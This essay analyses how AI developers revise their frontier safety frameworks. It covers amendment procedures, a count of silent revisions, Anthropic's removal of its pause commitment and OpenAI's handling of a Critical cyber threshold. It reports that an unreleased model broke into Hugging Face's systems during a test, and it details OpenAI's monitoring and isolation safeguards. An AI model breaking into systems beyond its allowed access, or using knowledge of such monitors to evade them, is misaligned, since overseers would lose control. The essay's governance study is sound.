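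OpenAI follows a stricter procedure for updating its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal obligations. The legal department runs the process, and the company presents material updates "for oversight" to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI must also publish the changes and its justifications within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, has no such deadline. Outsiders can therefore count on an explanation when OpenAI changes its account of how it complies with the law, but not when it changes the promises that go beyond the law.

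Google DeepMind's amendment clause is the hardest to assess because it does not name the decision-makers. Google DeepMind reviews its framework every year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, has been materially undermined. Each review covers both adequacy and adherence. The governance bodies receive the findings with the new version of the framework, but the clause does not specify whether they can reject that version. Elsewhere, Google (2026) names two bodies that might have a part in amending the framework: Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

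### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

A board that votes on every change may still have little influence. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, control over what happens. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. Some projects are so bad that picking one blindly is not worth the risk, so a superior who has learned nothing approves the subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough.

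If the superior becomes informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate in effect decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose a board can form its own view of one proposed change in five, while management understands nine in ten. The board has the formal right to decide in every case, but it in effect decides in only 20%. Management has real authority in 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and in the remaining 8% nobody knows enough to propose anything.

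The way to raise *E* is to give the board information that does not depend on management's view. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust receive each risk report with the internal criticism of it, and the board gets quarterly updates on reports of possible violations. The Trust can also demand an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. This last right may be more useful than being consulted on amendments, because it lets the Trust learn things management would not have told it.

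Aghion and Tirole point out that closer supervision has a drawback, because subordinates put less effort into proposals if they expect their superior to overrule them. This drawback may be acceptable for a safety framework, since management has strong commercial reasons to propose changes anyway, and a board would lose little if it received fewer proposals to loosen a threshold.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has almost no formal authority, but it reads the test results and writes the assessment, so a busy chief executive may follow its advice nearly every time. The group's real authority depends on its having similar interests to the chief executive. It is weakest when a safety concern would delay an important product, which is also when the public most needs the group to prevail. OpenAI's board can only reverse decisions, so it must notice the problem and act. Under Anthropic's clause,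 a board with doubts about an amendment can stop it by withholding approval.

### A pause that costs 10 and saves 15

Hart and Moore analyse how a buyer and a seller renegotiate a contract in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). The two sign the contract, spend money preparing for the trade, and only then learn what the goods will cost and be worth. They can revise the price if both agree. A court can see whether the goods changed hands, but if they did not, it cannot tell which side was responsible. Hart and Moore find that the two will trade whenever trade is worthwhile, but will usually invest too little beforehand, because each expects the other to capture part of the return.

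The public that receives a developer's promise has no such right to consent. This matters when a developer has promised to pause if its model reaches a threshold, and the model then reaches it. In an example with invented numbers, the pause would cost the developer 10 in lost business and spare the public 15 in expected harm.

If the public had a veto, the developer could offer to pay to be released from the promise. It would pay at most 10, which is what the pause costs it. The public would want at least 15, so no deal would be possible and the pause would go ahead. Together, the two sides would be better off by 5 than without the pause.

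If the developer can revise its promise alone, it compares the 10 it would save by dropping the pause with what it would lose by revising. Suppose it would lose 4 in reputation. It then drops the pause and comes out 6 ahead, while the public loses 15. The joint loss is 5 before counting the lost reputation, and 9 if none of that 4 goes to anyone else, such as a competitor that wins extra business.

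The calculation changes if a rival has already released a similar model with weak safeguards. Attackers can use that model, so the pause now spares the public a loss of only 3. If the public has a veto, it would accept any payment above 3 and the developer would pay anything below 10, so they would agree to drop the pause. A developer that could revise alone would drop it too. Dropping the pause is efficient under both regimes, with a joint gain of 7 before any loss of reputation, but the public is compensated for its loss only if it has a veto.

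In general, let *c* be the cost of the pause to the developer, *b* its benefit to the public and *r* the reputation that the developer loses by revising. A public with a veto gives up the pause if *c* is greater than *b*, while a developer acting alone drops it if *c* is greater than *r*. The revision is therefore harmful whenever *c* is greater than *r* but less than *b*, as when *c* is 10, *r* is 4 and *b* is 15. The developer can also make the opposite mistake. If *c* were still 10 but *r* were 12 and *b* only 3, it would keep a pause that cost more than it was worth, just to avoid the criticism. Reputation would produce the right decision every time only if *r* always equalled *b*, and there is no particular reason why it should. Customers and employees react to what they notice, and the people at risk from a model may not be among them.

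A veto also has problems. The public cannot easily accept a payment as a group, so a regulator or other representative would have to bargain for it. If compensation were impossible, a representative who cared only about the public's safety would insist on a pause worth 3 to the public, even though it would cost the developer 10. If compensation were possible, the representative could ask for 9 in return for giving up a benefit of 3, and the developer might spend heavily to avoid the negotiation.

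A developer that can revise its framework alone can therefore make both useful and harmful changes, and can justify either by saying that circumstances have changed. To tell them apart, an outsider would have to know *b*, but the developer estimates *b* and has an interest in keeping the estimate low.

### When a rival releases first

OpenAI has written a term for the situation in which a rival's conduct reduces the value of its own precautions. OpenAI considers the possibility that another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the level of safeguards it requires in the same area of capability. It may do so only under these conditions:

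- OpenAI judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that, under this clause, OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause covers Critical capability, but it permits only a lower level of safeguards. OpenAI's only rule at that level is to halt until it has written some safeguards, so readers cannot tell whether an "adjustment" could end the halt.

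In the example, OpenAI has said in advance that it may drop the pause when *b* falls from 15 to 3. This is better than an unwritten freedom to do so, because the required public acknowledgement makes it harder to reduce safeguards unnoticed, and the last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards all the way to a careless rival's level. But the clause doesn't assign the findings to anyone outside the company. They follow the normal route from the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive. The last condition is also less strict when the rival is less careful. If the rival has no safeguards, even weak ones would satisfy it.

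The condition on overall risk has another weakness when several developers apply it, because each compares its release with a world that already contains the others' models. If five developers in turn release models that each raise the yearly risk of a catastrophe by a tenth of its level at the time, each might call its own addition small, but together they would raise the risk by 61%. To address this, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other models. When it relies on such a comparison while the risk across the industry is high, it must also describe its competitors' safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it did to encourage regulation.

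OpenAI's conditions in the rival-release clause may rarely apply, because OpenAI can also take rivals into account when judging whether a release's safeguards are good enough. One factor the Safety Advisory Group considers in that judgement is "the baseline risk from other deployments", which includes other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and public evidence of their safeguards. The clause's conditions do not apply to this judgement, so OpenAI could decide that modest safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, partly because a rival's model is already available, without announcing any adjustment.

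Google DeepMind compares its safeguards with other developers' as part of its ordinary procedure, rather than under a special clause. For misuse, it reasons that releasing its model probably adds little risk if similarly capable models with few protections are already available. For security, it can accept less than its recommended level if its security still matches or exceeds what others apply to comparable models. Google DeepMind can therefore meet the security test by equalling other developers, whereas OpenAI has to exceed its rival's safeguards to use its clause. If several companies used Google DeepMind's test, none would have to improve its security before the others did.

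### Preparing for a halt that may never come

The damage from a revision can begin years before the developer drops the pause, if the developer expects to be able to drop it.

Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin describe the underlying problem in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995). A bank lends money for projects without knowing which will be quick and which slow. Suppose a slow project needs 100 to start and another 100 to finish, and then returns 130 to the bank. If the bank recognised such a project at the outset, it would refuse the loan, because it would lose 70. But once it has spent the first 100, it can spend 100 more and get back 130, so it keeps lending. The owners of slow projects foresee this, so they don't believe the bank's threat to cut them off, which would otherwise deter them from applying.

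A developer's board is in a similar position when a model reaches a threshold. The company has already paid for the training, so the board weighs only what a halt would cost from then on. But the developer is also the borrower, since it chose earlier how much to spend on preparation. If it expects to excuse itself from halting, it has less reason to prepare.

The pause example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that, a year before the model is ready, the developer can spend 6 on safeguards that would protect the public as well as the pause would and make the pause unnecessary. If the promise is firm, the developer spends 6 to avoid losing 10. If it can revise the promise at a cost of 4, it saves the 6 and revises. The public then suffers a harm of 15 that spending 6 would have prevented, so the joint loss before counting reputation is 9, rather than the 5 found by looking only at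 the moment of revision.

A veto helps only if its holder is prepared to use it. If a government could refuse amendments but always gave way once a valuable model was waiting, developers would expect that and prepare no more than they do now. For banks, Dewatripont and Maskin suggest dividing the lending among several. A small bank that cannot afford the second loan has to find another lender. It then has less reason to monitor the project closely, since the other lender will get much of the return. That makes the second loan less profitable, so the threat to stop funding the project becomes credible. Requiring a second body's approval could similarly make a developer's promise firmer by making it harder to excuse the company at the last moment. Anthropic requires such approval when a decision about a model relies on its rivals' conduct, but not when it amends the policy.

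Developers' own statements suggest that they prepare more when their promises are firm. Anthropic says its policy succeeded in the past as a "forcing function" for work that would otherwise have been hard to prioritise, and it hopes its Roadmap will do the same. But Anthropic can change the Roadmap's goals more easily than firm promises, so the Roadmap should work less well unless missing a published goal turns out to be embarrassing enough.

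OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached a Critical level. It could use an update to write the missing safeguards in time, as the threat of a halt should make it do, but it could equally use one to move the threshold or remove the halt. The statement also gave its staff notice that the rule they were preparing for was likely to change before it applied.

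### Why a permitted change can feel like a breach

A change that follows the amendment clause breaks no rule, but people often react as if it did. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) offers an explanation, arguing that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to.

Suppose the miller and the baker agree that a delivery will cost between 80 and 120. The baker feels entitled to pay 80 and the miller feels entitled to receive 120, so at a price of 100 each feels 20 worse off than they should be. Hart and Moore assume that people with such a grievance do what the contract requires but withhold the extra effort that no court could order, which is called shading. If the damage from shading equals a quarter of their combined grievance of 40, the two lose 10 between them. A fixed price of 100 would have avoided this loss, but it would have left them unable to adjust if wheat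 became very expensive. Making a contract more flexible therefore helps the parties adapt but also causes more resentment.

Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested the idea in a laboratory market in *Contracts as Reference Points—Experimental Evidence* (2011). Buyers offered either a fixed price or a price range from which they would choose later. Sellers could deliver low quality at a small cost to themselves, and did so more often when the contract set a range.

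A standard such as "sufficiently minimize" works like the price range. Readers expect the strictest reasonable interpretation, while the developer feels free to choose a more lenient one. An amendment clause widens the range much further because it lets the developer replace the standard itself. In the dispute over ASL-4, Anthropic pointed to the policy in force, while its critics held the company to the 2023 text. Fortune similarly compared OpenAI's April 2025 revision with the company's earlier statement that it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk".

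The theory fits frameworks imperfectly. Hart and Moore assume that the parties made their contract in a competitive market, which gives them a reason to accept its terms as fair. The public never agreed to a framework's terms, and many people know a framework only from a headline that left out the amendment clause. Most of the public also has no way to shade. Someone who fears a biological attack may be furious about a weaker threshold, but they do no work for the developer that they could do less well in response.

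Employees are much more like the people in the model. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of them and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, though it may withhold highly sensitive information. Researchers who joined partly because of a safety policy can leave or work less hard if they resent a change to it, and the developer would have no legal complaint against them.

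A developer can try to prevent the resentment by lowering expectations in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI both call their frameworks living documents. Readers who take this warning seriously will feel less cheated by a revision, but they will also have less reason to rely on the promise in the meantime. The more people trust OpenAI, as it asks them to, the more they will object when it uses its right to change the text.

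## How developers have rewritten their frameworks

When a developer revises its framework, it usually publishes an account of the changes, such as a changelog or a blog post. Few readers check that account against the text, because comparing two versions of a long policy line by line is slow. A silent revision is a material change that the developer's account does not identify. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, provides the first systematic count of these changes.

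### Counting silent revisions

Zhu gathered 43 framework documents from the twelve developers, along with nine companion documents and the developers' accounts of their revisions. The 43 include files that a developer had replaced without changing the version number. Seven developers had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and followed 710 commitments through them. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which the developer undertakes to do something, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".

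For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Zhu also recorded new commitments. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not.

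Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the developer's account alone. A change was announced if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it was silent. If *M* is the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number partially announced and *S* the number silent, the silent revision rate has two forms:

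strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Eight of the twelve revisions came with the developer's account of what had changed. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which developers fully announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The strict rate, which counts every change that was not fully announced, is 252/392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only changes that were not announced at all, is 118/392, or 30%.

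| Revision | Date of new version | Material changes | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 47 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 30 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 17 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
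| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 11 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 11 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, first draft to second | February 2025 | 1 | 1 | No account | No account |
| xAI, second draft to final | August 2025 | 34 | 17 | No account | No account |
| xAI, August to December | December 2025 | 9 | 1 | No account | No account |
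| xAI, December to June | June 2026 | 44 | 24 | No account | No account |

Across all twelve revisions, developers made 306 changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The figure excludes 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of revisions weakened the framework as a whole. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became looser in one respect and stricter in another. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

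Under the strict definition, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient definition, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Developers mentioned the general area of a change about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but they were less likely to say that a change was a weakening than that it was a strengthening.

In 2023, for example, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures its policy required. In its first revision, in October 2024, it wrote that if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which it could do with simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu coded the change as a weakening, and as silent because the changelog does not mention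 it. In the changelog, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic could fairly object that another part of its policy still contained a promise to pause. As late as version 2.2, Anthropic promised that if a model in training matched one that required ASL-3 security, it would pause training until that security was in place. Zhu's method compares each commitment with its closest counterpart, so it can overstate a loss when another clause covers part of what was removed.

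### How far to trust the figures

A Claude model helped with the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Other runs of Claude models repeated the coding, recoded the disputed entries without seeing the earlier answers, and coded a separate sample. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disagreements, and no other human coded anything independently. Models from the same family may make the same misreadings. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies under study, though the results are unfavorable to it, since its two revisions account for 103 of the 230 weakenings.

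The models agreed closely on which changes were material and on their direction, but much less on whether the developer had announced them. On the separate sample, two of the models scored 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement with Zhu's codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced. They lowered the strict rate in the sample only slightly, from 58% to 55% or 52%.

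The lenient rate is less stable than the strict rate. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates also depend on how changes are counted. If a whole section of a framework counts as one change, and that change counts as announced when the developer announced any part of it, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

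The study has no comparison group, so we can't tell whether 64% is high. Banks and drug companies also revise their internal policies, and their summaries may leave out just as much. Omitting a change from a changelog also doesn't prove that the developer meant to hide it. People who write changelogs tend to describe the themes they had in mind, and may not notice every commitment that changed under each theme. This would explain why omissions are uneven better than it explains why weakenings go unannounced more often, but even that pattern could arise if the writers were proud of what they had added.

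### The pause commitment that Anthropic removed

The largest revision in the study is version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic dropped its public commitment to hold back dangerous models until they had adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included that commitment.

That commitment always had an exception, which GovAI traces through the versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. In 2024 Anthropic widened it to allow lower safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, since Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious effort to persuade the US government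 to act.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the promise to pause gave way to a set of competitor-contingent commitments, whose force depends on what rival developers do. They cover three situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
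- **All competitors are careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could match the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it need not delay anything.

Anthropic originally defined "highly capable" models as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year, but it has since revised that definition. Neither promise of delay covers less capable models, or what may be the most likely case, in which several companies have highly capable models and at least one of those companies is careless.

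Anthropic kept some unconditional promises. It would maintain its ASL-3 protections and publish a risk report every three to six months. But it moved stronger protection against theft by governments into its recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless, and now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals are careful or far behind.

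### The case for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused to add safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In terms of the earlier pause example, Anthropic was predicting that *b*, the public benefit of its pause, would be small or even negative.

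In its announcement, Anthropic added that the evidence about danger was less clear than it had hoped. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had once hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but evidence this ambiguous was unlikely to do so.

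Holden Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, gave a more personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky was mainly concerned that the old policy put pressure on risk assessment. Anthropic's leadership thought models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect such models from state-backed thieves by then without drastically slowing development. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed such a threshold, the policy would force a pause that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed, but thought the company had made no unreasonable decisions as a result.

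This suggests a drawback of firm promises that the pause example left out. In that example, the developer could prepare for the threshold or revise its promise when the model reached it. A developer can also decide that the model has not reached the threshold, and the harsher the consequence, the more tempting that finding becomes. One remedy is to remove the consequence, and another would be to keep it and have someone outside the company judge whether the model has crossed the threshold.

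Karnofsky also disagreed with a common reading of Anthropic's argument, in which every developer would like to slow down if the others did too. Karnofsky believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If so, a promise to be careful when others are careful will seldom take effect.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Much of the argument over version 3.0 mixes up whether Anthropic was allowed to make the change, whether it told people about it, and whether it had good enough reasons.

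The policy permitted the change. Even Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and is one of the sharpest critics, accepts that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it. Critics object to what the company had led people to believe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and made it harder for anyone to trust it, or for AI companies and governments to trust each other. Mowshowitz quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Habryka reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

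Anthropic employees who replied conceded much of this. Karnofsky wrote that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Drake Thomas said that the text of the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement and agreed that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety. Hubinger maintained that the remark had been about where the lines were, not a prediction that they would never move.

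GovAI is less troubled, partly because the exception had always made the commitment conditional. But the exception did not cover what Anthropic did. Under the 2024 text, it applied only if another developer was at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. Mowshowitz observes that the company can now cross a threshold first, even if the risk it adds is large. Anthropic broke no rule in its policy, but it withdrew an assurance that it had encouraged people to rely on.

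Anthropic disclosed the central change fairly well but many of the smaller ones badly. It explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, and did so before it needed the looser terms. Mowshowitz gives it credit for this, since a silent breach later, or a rewrite just before a release, would have been worse. But Anthropic's announcement referred to "more realistic unilateral commitments" and never used the word "pause". Karnofsky was blunter, but in a post written in a personal capacity.

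Of the 86 material changes in version 3.0, Zhu found 58 silent under the strict definition and 27 under the lenient one. For instance, Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. GovAI likewise found no explanation for the removal of radiological and nuclear risks. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic calls the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement for the rest. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up comparison for version 3.0, its biggest revision, although it did for the version before it and the four after it.

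Anthropic could also have told people sooner. According to Thomas, staff had wide access to early discussion of a similar policy by January 2025. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 that spring without telling readers that it was considering giving up the central commitment. Anyone who joined the company in 2025 because of that commitment would have wanted to know, even though the change was still under discussion and the board approved it only shortly before it took effect.

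Whether the change was justified is the hardest question to judge. GovAI thinks Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the commitment and actually pause, keep the commitment and use the exception when the time came, or drop the commitment openly and add new forms of transparency. GovAI prefers the last, because the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. GovAI's first reaction was "rather negative", but it became more favourable after examining the risk reports and the roadmap more closely. It still thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and it worries that other companies will copy the change without the transparency.

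Mowshowitz answers that a list of goals puts much less pressure on a company than the threat of having to stop, and that a company can excuse nearly anything by pointing to a more careless competitor. Karnofsky expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to supply enough pressure, especially since the new goals are more realistic. Chris Painter of METR worries that without a single threshold that can set off an alarm and halt development, danger can build up gradually, with no moment at which anybody has to react.

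Anthropic's reasons are strongest against an unconditional pause, which could hand the lead to a careless rival. They are much weaker when Anthropic reaches a dangerous capability first but cannot show that its lead is secure. The company could have kept the old exception for careless rivals and changed nothing else, or drafted the new policy and held it back until it needed the exception. Karnofsky considered the second option and admitted that it would not "obviously" have been wrong. One objection was that staff would have had to work under two incompatible plans, a real drawback that the company could have reduced by telling them which plan to follow. The other objection, that using the exception would probably have alarmed nobody, is a guess about public opinion.

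### Later versions and a pause in releases

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In version 3.1, of April 2026, it added a statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment required it to. Anthropic described the update as mostly clarification, but Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its right to demand external reviews. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to see the unredacted risk reports. Version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 employees and gave the rest a minimally redacted copy, because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

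Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced that the company was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Mowshowitz had promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and it is too early to tell whether this pause will qualify. It is narrower than the pause in the 2023 policy, because a company can stop releasing models and still train them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers need to slow down but still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

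### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a number from a threshold. The earlier text concerned AI that substantially accelerated progress in the field, "e.g. 2x", from its rate in 2020–2024. The new text referred only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, but this one became less precise. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to consider competitors' risks when deciding on a release. Zhu found 17 weakenings in that revision and judged that the company had fully announced none of them. Version 3.1 was better, with ten strengthenings and six weakenings. Google DeepMind announced eight of the strengthenings but again fully announced none of the weakenings.

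Meta made its most striking change in April 2026, when it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as the measure for models at its "high" risk threshold, and quoted both phrases in its changelog. The change is smaller than the wording suggests, because the old framework already called for mitigations to bring such a model down to moderate risk, and the new one forbids external deployment without strong evidence that they have done so. Zhu coded this as a change in both directions. In the same revision, Meta added 57 commitments, more than any other developer.

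An earlier change at Meta was much harder to notice. In March 2025 the company replaced its framework with an altered file that carried the same version number. Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the description of the models the framework covered, so it now applied only to models that exceeded the abilities of existing frontier models.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu could not calculate a silent revision rate for it. In August 2025, besides dropping the thresholds in its draft, it weakened its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Its December 2025 framework still had one clear numerical limit. xAI would deploy a system only if the system gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. This was a lenient standard, but an outsider could have checked it. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with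 a promise to judge whether each risk was "acceptable".

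## Two thresholds that models reached in 2026

In the second half of 2026, two developers had to act on thresholds without having fully specified what would happen when they were reached. OpenAI's model Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified safeguards. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

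### The wording of the halt

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. At that level, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

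The clause applies to a model that has the capability but gives no instruction for one that might have it. The framework partly fills this gap elsewhere by requiring extra safeguards during development for any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. It is also unclear whether "further development" means work on the model that has the capability, on its successors, or on all frontier models.

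To end the halt, OpenAI only has to specify the safeguards, which it could do in a document. A separate passage requires a Critical system to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so OpenAI would also have to build them to comply with the whole framework. But the framework does not require anyone outside OpenAI to confirm that it has built them.

### What OpenAI stopped

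OpenAI had another reason besides Astra to slow down that summer. During a security test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

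On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security controls and allowed the rest to continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

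On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider pause. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other workloads were waiting to move to more secure environments. Smaller training runs continued. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

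The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI gave that date on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and said that its safeguards were good enough for release. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI kept developing Astra under stricter controls, so this was not a halt in the ordinary sense. The company's best defence is that the clause never took full effect. OpenAI did not confirm the Critical rating until it had written and installed new safeguards, so on this reading it never knew it had a Critical model while lacking safeguards for it. The wording allows that reading, but a developer could then avoid any halt by finishing its safeguards before its assessment.

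In Astra's case, though, OpenAI acted on a suspicion when the halt clause allowed it to wait for proof. A cautious company would do the same with a model that might already be dangerous to train.

### Safeguards for the Critical level

OpenAI set out its new safeguards in its announcements and in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model. For work inside the company, they included:

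- stronger isolation of any workload that runs code written by a model, with barriers between risky workloads and the internet;
- encryption of Astra's saved weights and tighter control over who can use them;
- alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use;
- automated monitoring whenever Astra uses tools.

Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses computing power equal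 to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. It also monitored the model for unauthorised actions. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, users may have to review a flagged action before the task can continue.

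These are substantial measures, but OpenAI did not turn them into a general standard before the release. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but released Astra under the old version. Readers who knew what OpenAI had done for Astra still could not tell what it would have to do for the next model.

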